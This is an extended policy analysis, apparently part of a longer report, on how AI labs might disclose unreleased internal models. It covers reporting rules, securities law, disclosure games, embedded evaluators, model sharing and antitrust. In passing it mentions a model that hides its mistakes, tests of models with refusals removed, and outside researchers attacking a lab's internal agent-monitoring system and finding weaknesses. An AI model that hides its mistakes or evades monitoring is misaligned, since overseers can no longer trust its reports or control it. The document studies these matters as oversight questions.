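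The order applied to models that Anthropic was already offering, but it could affect what any lab reveals about its next model. Suppose announcing an unreleased model is worth $50 million to a lab in investment and recruitment, and a 19-day ban after release would cost it $400 million. The announcement is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a ban by less than 12.5 percentage points. A lab with an extraordinary model may worry about this more than a lab with a modest improvement, which would give the labs with the most capable models the most reason to stay silent.

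How labs respond should depend on what they think prompts the government to act. If they think officials react to public alarm, labs may say less in public while still briefing the government. If officials react to what they learn in testing, giving them voluntary access to models becomes risky, and labs may test less or avoid presenting worrying results. If releasing a model prompts a ban, labs may keep more models for internal use. The government might still be able to restrict those models, because American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export.

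The order could also make labs more open with officials. A lab might brief them early because a government that learns about a dangerous model only at launch may be more likely to panic than one that has known about it for months.

Labs could judge these risks more easily if they knew the rules. But as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). This secrecy probably makes labs more cautious than a clear threshold would.

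Labs have kept making disclosures since June. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August, and OpenAI has said publicly that Astra reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity. This is some evidence against a severe chilling effect, though outsiders can't see what labs chose not to disclose.

### What a listed company owes its investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so American securities law now requires it to publish more information, though not everything that might interest investors. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against misleading investors, but a half-truth can. If Anthropic told investors that it had no model much better than its public ones while its staff were using one, it could be liable even if every benchmark score it published was correct.

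The information also has to be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company. If an unreleased model has a 20% chance of raising a company's value by 10%, the expected gain is 2%, which might be material. A one-point gain on an internal index is probably not material.

Even if a model is material to investors, Anthropic can usually stay silent about it until it makes a related statement, files a report that must cover the subject, or sells more shares. A share sale has already led to one disclosure. Anthropic reported a 45-fold increase in code per engineer in an October 2026 securities filing, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

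Securities law may be stricter than SB 53 about model theft. Under rules adopted in 2023, a listed company must normally publish a notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. The theft of a leading lab's best unreleased model would almost certainly be material. Under SB 53, the lab might not have to tell California's emergency office, because the law covers such a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

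The potential cost of misleading investors is also much higher. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If the truth about a model came out and the shares fell by 1%, investors would lose about $17.5 billion, and some of them could sue.

Even so, Anthropic may not say much more about its unreleased models. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years, and neither routinely tells investors about theirs. A listed company also has reasons to say less. Its lawyers will want to check any claim that could move the share price, and staff who talk casually about an impressive result could help someone trade on it illegally. Securities law will probably make Anthropic's statements about capabilities more careful, but it does little for people who need to know about a danger that doesn't affect profits.

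The rule against giving important information to selected investors shouldn't prevent labs from reporting to evaluators. A company can still tell a regulator, or an outside assessor who agrees to keep the information confidential.

### What a fuller report would contain

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let labs decide what goes into an internal-use summary. Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap with a list of questions in four categories. They choose four to start with, one from each category, whose answers they think would give outsiders a lot of information with little burden on the labs.

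| Category | Examples of what a lab would report | Question to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, and the share of internal computing that goes to these models | Broadly, how do internal models differ from public ones in relevant abilities? |
| Usage | Types of task, and how long models work without human direction | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? |
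| Safety measures | Results of attempts to defeat the monitoring | What safeguards are in place? |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, and roughly how many employees have access | Which worrying behaviours does the lab monitor, and how would it respond? |

The proposal covers any model a lab uses for sensitive work such as AI research or training new models, even if the public can use it too. Stix and colleagues would count only models that nobody outside the lab can use. The broader definition seems better for judging risks inside a lab, since a released model with access to the training system can also do damage there. The narrower one is better for measuring how far labs' unreleased models are ahead of the ones they sell.

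Only one of the four starting questions is about capability, and the word "broadly" in it allows a vague answer. Telling the public that an internal model is "somewhat better at hacking" would be reasonable, but a regulator would need test scores and the conditions of the tests. The question about human review is more promising. If a lab reported that humans reviewed 90% of changes to its training process, then 40% in the next report, it would reveal a major shift in how it works without telling rivals what the changes were.

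Charnock and colleagues recognise that some public disclosures could make a race worse. If a lab reported publicly that it had moved a large share of its computing to internal models, rivals might do the same. They suggest publishing a general summary and giving exact figures to regulators or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. They also suggest letting labs delay publishing how their models are related, so that a report doesn't reveal a new training run months before the model's release.

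Stix and colleagues would start earlier, with a system card that a lab completes before its staff use a model. The lab would share the card only with selected recipients, including government agencies and employees with security clearance. They suggest that governments could offer help with energy and security in return, which might encourage labs to take part. They also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that most uses of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. California later ruled out that reading by defining deployment as giving a third party access to a model.

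A card written before internal use would be timely but sometimes badly incomplete, as Anthropic's early checks on Claude Mythos Preview were. A regulator would have to treat the first version as provisional and would need an update once staff had used the model for a while.

### Testing with and without safeguards

To separate capability from risk, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want labs to test each model twice for dangerous abilities, first in a version that doesn't refuse requests and then with its safeguards in place. The first test estimates what someone could do with the model if they stole it or got round its safeguards. The second shows how well the safeguards work.

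To show why a report should cover both a model's knowledge and its refusals, Bowen and colleagues tested four models that are now old. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. But when asked 39 questions that a model ought to refuse, GPT-4o answered about half, while o1 answered between 10% and 15%, or roughly four to six questions. The two models would have looked equally dangerous if only their knowledge had been reported, and reporting only refusals would have hidden how much o1 knew.

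Bowen and colleagues argue that weak refusals are a warning even when a model can't help anyone build a weapon, because the lab may use the same methods on a later model that is dangerous. This is a good argument for telling regulators both what a model can do and how well it refuses, though a weaker one for delaying a harmless model.

The proposal needs some changes for models that only staff use. Labs often give researchers versions with few refusals, so refusal rates are a poor measure of internal safety. The second test should instead measure whether the lab's monitoring and access limits can stop a model, or an employee, from doing harm. A lab would also have to protect the version without safeguards from thieves, who would want that version in particular.

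Bowen and colleagues would accept a public statement of which danger thresholds a model has crossed, without exact scores. They would give government testers the full methods and results, and let them examine the unprotected model.

### When should a lab report?

Suppose a lab's staff start using a model on 5 January. More training makes it much stronger by 10 March, and the lab releases it on 15 August. The table compares three rules. A release-triggered rule requires a report at launch. A quarterly rule requires one on the last day of each quarter. A threshold-triggered rule requires one within 15 days of a model crossing a set capability level. The March version is the first to cross it. Under the last two rules, the public gets a short summary 30 days after the regulator gets the full report.

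| Rule | Regulator learns of the January version | Regulator learns of the March version | Public learns of the March version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-triggered | 15 August | 15 August | 15 August |
| Quarterly | 31 March | 31 March | 30 April |
| Threshold-triggered | No separate report | 25 March | 24 April |

Under the release-triggered rule, everyone waits 158 days to hear about the stronger version. Under the federal framework, the government could hear as early as 16 July. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models in August could handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as the best models in March could, so the lab would probably be using something better by the time it reported. If the lab decided in July not to release the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch, it would never have to report it.

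Tying reports to releases has other drawbacks. Labs are under great pressure to launch on time, so if a careful assessment takes four weeks and the launch is two weeks away, staff will probably finish a worse one by then. The rule also makes releasing a model more burdensome than keeping it for internal use, even though theft and sabotage can happen long before release. Its main advantage is convenience, since labs already publish system cards at launch.

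Quarterly reports avoid most of the rush, and they cover models that a lab never plans to sell. The delay depends on when in the quarter the lab finishes a model. In the example, the regulator hears about the March version after three weeks, but if the lab had finished it on 1 April, the wait would have been 90 days. The average wait would be about 45 days. California's quarterly rule is also less informative than the one in the table, because it covers only risk and gives the public no summary. Under SB 53, the public would still wait until August.

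The threshold-triggered rule is the fastest here, but only because the lab tested its model promptly and concluded that it had crossed the threshold. If the lab had waited until May to run the tests, the regulator would have heard in May at the earliest. If it had judged the model to be just below the threshold, nobody would have heard anything until August. This reliance on the lab's judgment is a serious weakness, because Anthropic and METR have already disagreed over whether models crossed such a threshold.

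Charnock and colleagues combine two of these approaches. A lab would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, or after 90 days without such a change. In the example, it would report in early January, again around 10 March, and then by 8 June if there were no other major change. They admit that "significant change" needs a clearer definition, and that frequent reports could become rushed or careless. One answer they discuss, proposed by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is to make a report's length depend on how much has changed. A lab could then reaffirm its previous safety argument in a page or two, and write a full report only after a big change.

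A less demanding rule would require labs to describe an unreleased model in their quarterly reports only if it was much more capable than their public ones and staff had used it for at least two months. The March version would qualify on 10 May and appear in the report of 30 June. The regulator would learn about it later than under the other quarterly rule, but more than six weeks before release. Labs might resist this rule less, because they wouldn't have to explain every experimental model.

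Under any rule that allows delayed reporting, a newer model's safety is judged from evidence about an older one. This is reasonable if the lab's safeguards are strong enough for the models it expects to have over the next six months or so. At the current pace, those models could handle tasks more than three times as long. If progress speeds up further, labs will need either stronger safeguards or more frequent reports.

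Quarterly reports, plus an extra one after a large jump in capability, seem best. The quarterly reports would cover models that a lab considers unremarkable, and the extra report would prevent a wait of up to three months when something important happens. Regulators would need to decide how large a jump triggers the extra report, because a lab could set the threshold high enough to avoid it.

### Who should see the details?

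Most of these proposals use tiered reporting, in which the public gets a summary and regulators or evaluators get the details. Charnock and colleagues would, for now, let each lab decide what belongs in each tier. That is practical, but a lab is likely to treat embarrassing facts as sensitive. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the government body receiving the full results should write the public summary. This seems better, provided the lab can point out genuine trade secrets before publication.

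The arrangement also depends on officials who can understand the reports. In California, the reports go to an agency best known for dealing with fires and earthquakes, and *Trust but Verify* calls for stronger expertise in evaluating AI. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. States with little expertise could then benefit from New York's work.

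Sharing increases the risk of a leak. If each office had a 3% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance that at least one of five offices would leak it would be about 14%. It would be safer to share the regulator's conclusions widely and keep test results and technical details in one or two places.

The public tier could still be more informative. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law doesn't require the report to include anything from the summaries of internal use. The report could include the number of labs with an internal model far more capable than their public ones.

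With so few leading labs, anonymity would be limited. If the office reported that two of five labs had such a model, each lab could work out how many of its four rivals had one. It wouldn't learn whom to copy or how, and the public would have an official figure to compare with the labs' own announcements.

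## Can disclosure be made standard without speeding up the race?

Left to themselves, labs tend to announce impressive results too eagerly and keep quiet about unflattering ones. These habits need different remedies, as two small games can show. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and each cell lists lab A's payoff first.

In the announcement game, each lab has an impressive result from an unreleased model.

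| | B stays silent | B announces |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A announces | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one of two labs, A and B, makes an announcement, it wins investors and recruits at the other's expense. If both do, the publicity cancels out, and each lab has rushed its work and given the other ideas. Each lab gets one point more by announcing, whatever the other does, so both announce and get 2 points each, though they would each get 3 if both stayed silent.

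In the risk game, each lab has found something worrying, such as a model that hides its mistakes.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A stays silent | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both labs report, they learn from each other's failures and neither seems unusually careless. A lab that reports alone looks like the dangerous one. Here, silence earns a lab one point more than reporting, whatever the other lab does, so both stay silent and get 2 points each.

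Each game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to labs that would like to slow down. The payoffs above leave out the public, which learns nothing when both labs stay silent about their results. A good rule would therefore get labs to publish their results without causing the rush.

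A common schedule could make disclosure standard without speeding up the race. Suppose both labs publish results from the same tests at the end of each quarter, and that publishing together without rushing still gives each a payoff of 3. A lab that announces a month early has an advantage for only a third of the quarter, so the gain from announcing falls from 1 to about a third. If rushing lowers a lab's payoff by more than that, or if announcing early carries a small penalty, both labs do better to wait. The schedule would work less well for a famous result that no standard test covers, such as the Riemann proof, which Levent Alpöge held back for only five days.

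A disclosure schedule does little to change the risk game, because a lab can publish its scores on time and leave out the problems. Getting labs to report problems takes an enforced duty. A lab gains one point by staying silent, so the expected penalty must be more than one point. If outsiders discover one in four hidden problems, the penalty for each discovered problem must be more than four points. If a point is worth $50 million, that is over $200 million, or more than 200 times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

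Labs play these games repeatedly, which might let them cooperate without any rule. If each lab cooperates until the other cheats, then stops for good, cheating gains one point now and loses one in every later round. Cooperation can then last if each lab values the next round at least half as much as the current one. But a lab can't retaliate against cheating it hasn't noticed. Voluntary restraint is much more likely to work in the announcement game, because everyone sees a premature announcement, while a concealed problem may go undetected for years.

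### Publishing together

Simultaneous disclosure is probably easier for dangers than for achievements. OpenAI tried to arrange a simultaneous announcement in September 2026, when it contacted Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster about Navier–Stokes, but the talks ended in a dispute over credit. Three months later, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about their discoveries in cryptography. Both had already told the government by then, and neither was publishing a result that the other could claim.

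Another option is conditional disclosure. Each lab gives its report to a trusted third party, which publishes the reports only if the other labs hand in theirs. In the risk game, this removes the outcomes where only one lab's report is published. A lab that hands in its report gets a payoff of 3 if its rival does the same and 2 if it doesn't, while a lab that holds back always gets 2, so taking part never leaves a lab worse off.

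A lab could still hand in a report that reveals little and get the payoff of 4 while its rival is candid, so the third party would have to check the contents. Requiring every lab to take part also lets any one of them block publication. If five labs are each independently 90% likely to hand in a report, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Publishing once any four have reported raises the chance of publication to 92%, and everyone can see which lab is missing.

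A third party could also publish pooled figures that name no company. Suppose four labs' best internal models have time horizons of 40, 50, 60 and 90 hours, and an evaluator publishes the average, 60. The lab at 90 can subtract its own figure and work out that its rivals average 50. The lab at 40 learns that its rivals average about 67, but not whether one of them is far ahead or all three are slightly ahead. Pooled figures are less likely than individual ones to reveal the kind of close race that makes labs cut their precautions.

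Pooling is less suitable for accident reports. Labs would report more accidents if nobody could tell whose they were, but then customers and regulators couldn't put pressure on the lab responsible, so a regulator would still need the names.

### Evaluators inside the labs

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that labs should improve their models more slowly, and proposed three steps. First, every leading lab would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian governments.

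The evaluators would check whether a lab was keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic's own reports already run to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators whether or not its rivals did. By November the evaluators had started work, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

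In the risk game, embedded evaluators make a hidden problem more likely to be discovered. If they find three in four hidden problems, the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile drops from four points to about 1.3, but a lab must still face some penalty when a hidden problem is found. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. This is a strong objection to the voluntary version. Bad publicity is a penalty of sorts, but a lab can reduce it if it can redact the evidence.

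Amodei's November essay partly answers the objection. It proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators, testing by the government or organisations it licenses, and risk assessments whenever labs start training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could also block a model's release, or even its internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Evaluators who work inside a lab can also find things that nobody thought to ask about. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR gathered information for its report on four labs. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to risk, so it couldn't make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group at METR could discuss them, and new considerations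 came up once more people could. In October 2026, by contrast, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI didn't know about and so could not have listed in a questionnaire.

The arrangement creates its own risk, because someone who has worked inside two labs knows things that each would like to learn about the other. Evaluators would need a separate team for each lab, and probably a ban on team members joining a competing lab soon afterwards.

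Amodei also hopes that competition will spread good practices, in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the risk game, this would reward candour. If a reputation for honesty is worth more than one point to a lab, reporting becomes the better choice whatever its rival does.

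In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this idea but doubts that it is enough. Candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. More importantly, he thinks that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", and that the company pushes others to race towards superintelligence by racing to stay in front. He agrees with Amodei that the threat of lawsuits can't keep AI safe without regulation, and that states should be free to go further than a federal law on frontier AI.

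### A delay between building a model and using it

The November essay also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself.

Amodei wants the delay to prevent AI from building its own successors without human understanding, but it would also make disclosure safer. A rival's new internal model is most alarming because it may already be speeding up the rival's research. If the rival couldn't use it that way for two or three months, other labs would have less reason to panic at the news. The rule would also force some disclosure, since a regulator would need a dated list of every internal model to enforce it.

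Much depends on what counts as "significantly greater" capability. Five successive improvements of 10% each compound to 61%, and a lab might argue that none of them was significant.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project supports the proposals on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. The group also likes waiting periods, but their effect in its model is modest. Even if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if labs kept to it throughout. These estimates are medians from wide distributions.

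The larger disagreement is about other countries. Amodei thinks a pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. It would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the project is right about how long this would take, disclosure rules that cover only American labs can't solve the problem, though they could still produce the methods and trained inspectors that a treaty would need.

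### Sharing the model itself

A more radical proposal, internal model transparency, would require a lab to give researchers at rival labs access to an unreleased model as soon as it began using the model internally. Labs now restrict rivals' access instead. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of GPT-5's launch.

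Requiring labs to share their models with rivals is meant to make automating AI research less profitable. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best scientific data. If Anthropic keeps its model to itself, it can use it to build a scientific model that beats Google DeepMind's. If it has to share, Google DeepMind can combine the same coding model with its own data to build the better scientific model, and Anthropic will have paid for a tool that helps its rival more than itself.

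Suppose a better research model costs 5 to build. With exclusive use, it is worth 8 to the lab that builds it, mostly because rivals fall behind. If three labs can all use it, it is worth only 3 to each. Their combined gain of 9 would exceed the cost, but no lab will spend 5 to gain 3, so each waits for another to build it. Economists call this free-riding and usually treat it as a problem, but here it is the intended effect because it slows progress without anyone having to order a slowdown.

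The mechanism fails if the model makes enough money in other ways, and customers pay a great deal for coding models. If sales brought the lab another 4, the model would be worth 7 and the lab would build it after all. The proposal's author acknowledges this and says sharing would remove only one motive for automating research.

The author also admits that the rule would probably speed up total progress at first, by helping laggards catch up. Suppose AI makes research go 2 times as fast at the leading lab, 1.5 times at the next and 1.2 times at the third. If all three get the leader's model, the total rises 28%, from 4.7 to 6. This increase comes as soon as the labs share their models, while any cut in investment affects only later models. If AI is a year or two from automating most AI research, the initial speed-up could matter more than the eventual slowdown.

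Sharing would also bring the labs closer together. In the race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, with enmity at 0.6, reducing a visible lead from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety from 50% to 17%. This somewhat overstates the risk from sharing, because the model's prize is fixed and sharing would make winning less valuable. But it would be rash to assume that a less valuable prize would fully offset the effect of a smaller lead.

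Enforcement is another problem, because a lab might give its rivals a weakened version or charge an absurdly high price. The author thinks these problems can be solved and that compliance is fairly easy to check, since an inspector only has to confirm that a model in wide internal use is also available to rivals. But the inspector has to know which models are in use, and a lab that wants to cheat won't mention the one it is withholding. Sharing would also make distillation easier.

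Disclosure would also let outsiders check a model for safety problems. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only, and if OpenAI had disclosed it, safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have found problems that OpenAI missed. A narrower rule, giving access only to rivals' safety teams and outside evaluators under confidentiality, seems the better place to start because it would keep most of that benefit and do much less to help lagging labs catch up.

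### Publishing nearly all the research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and humanity delays building it until 2040. Under what the plan calls total research transparency, anybody could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including code and experimental results, and could also pay to run experiments. The main exception would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would stay locked in data centres where even the companies' own researchers couldn't access them.

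To stop anyone stealing the model weights, the plan limits the data leaving the research data centres to about one megabyte a second and publishes a copy of everything that leaves. At that rate, a five-terabyte model would take 58 days to steal.

Publishing the research should reduce the incentive to race, for much the same reason that sharing models would. Suppose a lab is considering building models that no longer reason in readable English, which might make them more capable but harder to monitor. If every rival gets the design immediately, the lab takes on the danger for no lasting advantage. Cotra adds that outsiders, including experts at rival companies, could see directly whether a lab was following the rules, so regulators would not need to spell out every case in advance.

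Critics object that even a short head start is valuable, and that people could use the published techniques to make freely downloadable models far more dangerous. By the plan's own very rough estimates, about 67% of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects under total transparency. Keeping researchers and inspectors inside a security boundary and publishing only redacted reports would reduce that to about 47%, and stopping them from leaving or communicating at all would reduce it to about 14%. Labs might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they could no longer hide the results.

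Without an enforced limit on the pace of development, publishing everything would speed up the race, because everyone who was behind would catch up at once. It makes sense only as part of the international deal. Cotra would welcome full publication but calls it "a very tall order", since it would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead. Cotra expects to have to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditing.

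### When inspection reveals too much

Arms control negotiators have faced the same difficulty for a century. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) recounts Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's 2020 explanation of why arms control agreements are so rare, even though countries would save a great deal of money by not arming. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. A country that opens its bases to prove it has no banned missiles, for example, also shows its enemy where to bomb. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

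Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later explained why some technologies are harder to control than others. Inspectors have to see more when permitted and forbidden uses look alike, and they will see more than they need to when the technology is part of much of what a country does. AI has both problems, since a data centre can answer customers' questions and train a dangerous model on the same day. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a deal limited to superintelligence has a better chance. It argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, so countries might accept inspections that reveal more than they would like.

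Careful design can reduce the trade-off. When American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, the host country could put covers over them, which hid the design but not the number. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expects AI inspectors to have similar trouble protecting sensitive information. It also warns that governments may be less willing to fund costly verification while AI security is a low priority for them. The table shows what each proposal for labs would reveal and what it would hide.

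| Design | What rivals learn | What could still stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer on whether a model has crossed a threshold | Only the answer | Dangers that nobody wrote a test for |
| A pooled figure | Roughly where they stand against the average | Which lab is responsible |
| An embedded evaluator who publishes a summary | The summary, and whatever leaks | Anything the lab keeps from the evaluator |
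| Internal model transparency | What the model can do, but not how the lab built it | Models the lab doesn't declare |
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except the weights | Secret projects elsewhere |

Embedded evaluators seem the best compromise for now. They can see a great deal without publishing it, and their yes-or-no answers are more credible than the lab's own. But they help only if rivals trust them, so the arrangement would be harder to set up between the United States and China, where each side would want its own inspectors.

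### What competitors may agree on

Labs that set up a common disclosure system could break American competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause might be one of these. Safety may not be an accepted defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

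Disclosure carries less antitrust risk than a pause. A lab that publishes its own results has made no agreement with anyone, and courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. The risk rises when competitors privately share plans such as release dates, because that could help them avoid competing. But the common schedule that improves the outcome of the announcement game might attract a lawsuit if the labs arranged it themselves, since they would be agreeing not to promote their work early.

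Felstead points out that duties to notify, compliance checks and penalties for cheating make an agreement between labs credible, but also prove to a court that the agreement exists. Labs could reduce this legal risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor. But if one lab's failed test obliges the others to stop work, the contracts still work like a deal between competitors. The risk would be lower if the auditor only published its findings.

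Fear of antitrust law can stop labs from cooperating even where a court would allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have set this limit because they were worried about regulators.

In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs claim that the agreement could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver,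 and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives lawyers a reason to discourage executives from saying publicly what they would do if their rivals slowed down.

The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning that it would protect the leading labs from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. They have a point, since companies with a large market share could use a broad exemption to keep prices up as well as to keep models safe.

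A narrower exemption would be enough for disclosure. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and Felstead suggests a similar exemption for the risks of frontier AI. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July for a narrow exemption covering threat information. The bill would help labs share news of accidents and attacks, but it would do less to help them share capability levels.

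Labs may also have more freedom than they think. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several routes to joint safety work. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. One law also requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. That law might cover labs that test each other's unreleased models, though it excludes agreements to restrict output. Lawyers still disagree about whether the law is clear enough, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of contributors in November.

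The simplest answer is to require disclosure by law. Felstead argues that if a statute required labs to stop at a certain threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy, and the same reasoning applies to a statute that required them to report. Congress could set the dates, tests and penalties, so the labs would not have to agree on anything with each other. Felstead thought in June that such a law was the least likely solution in the near term. Until there is one, a lab can commit on its own, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators, which is legal but leaves it as the only lab reporting in the risk game.
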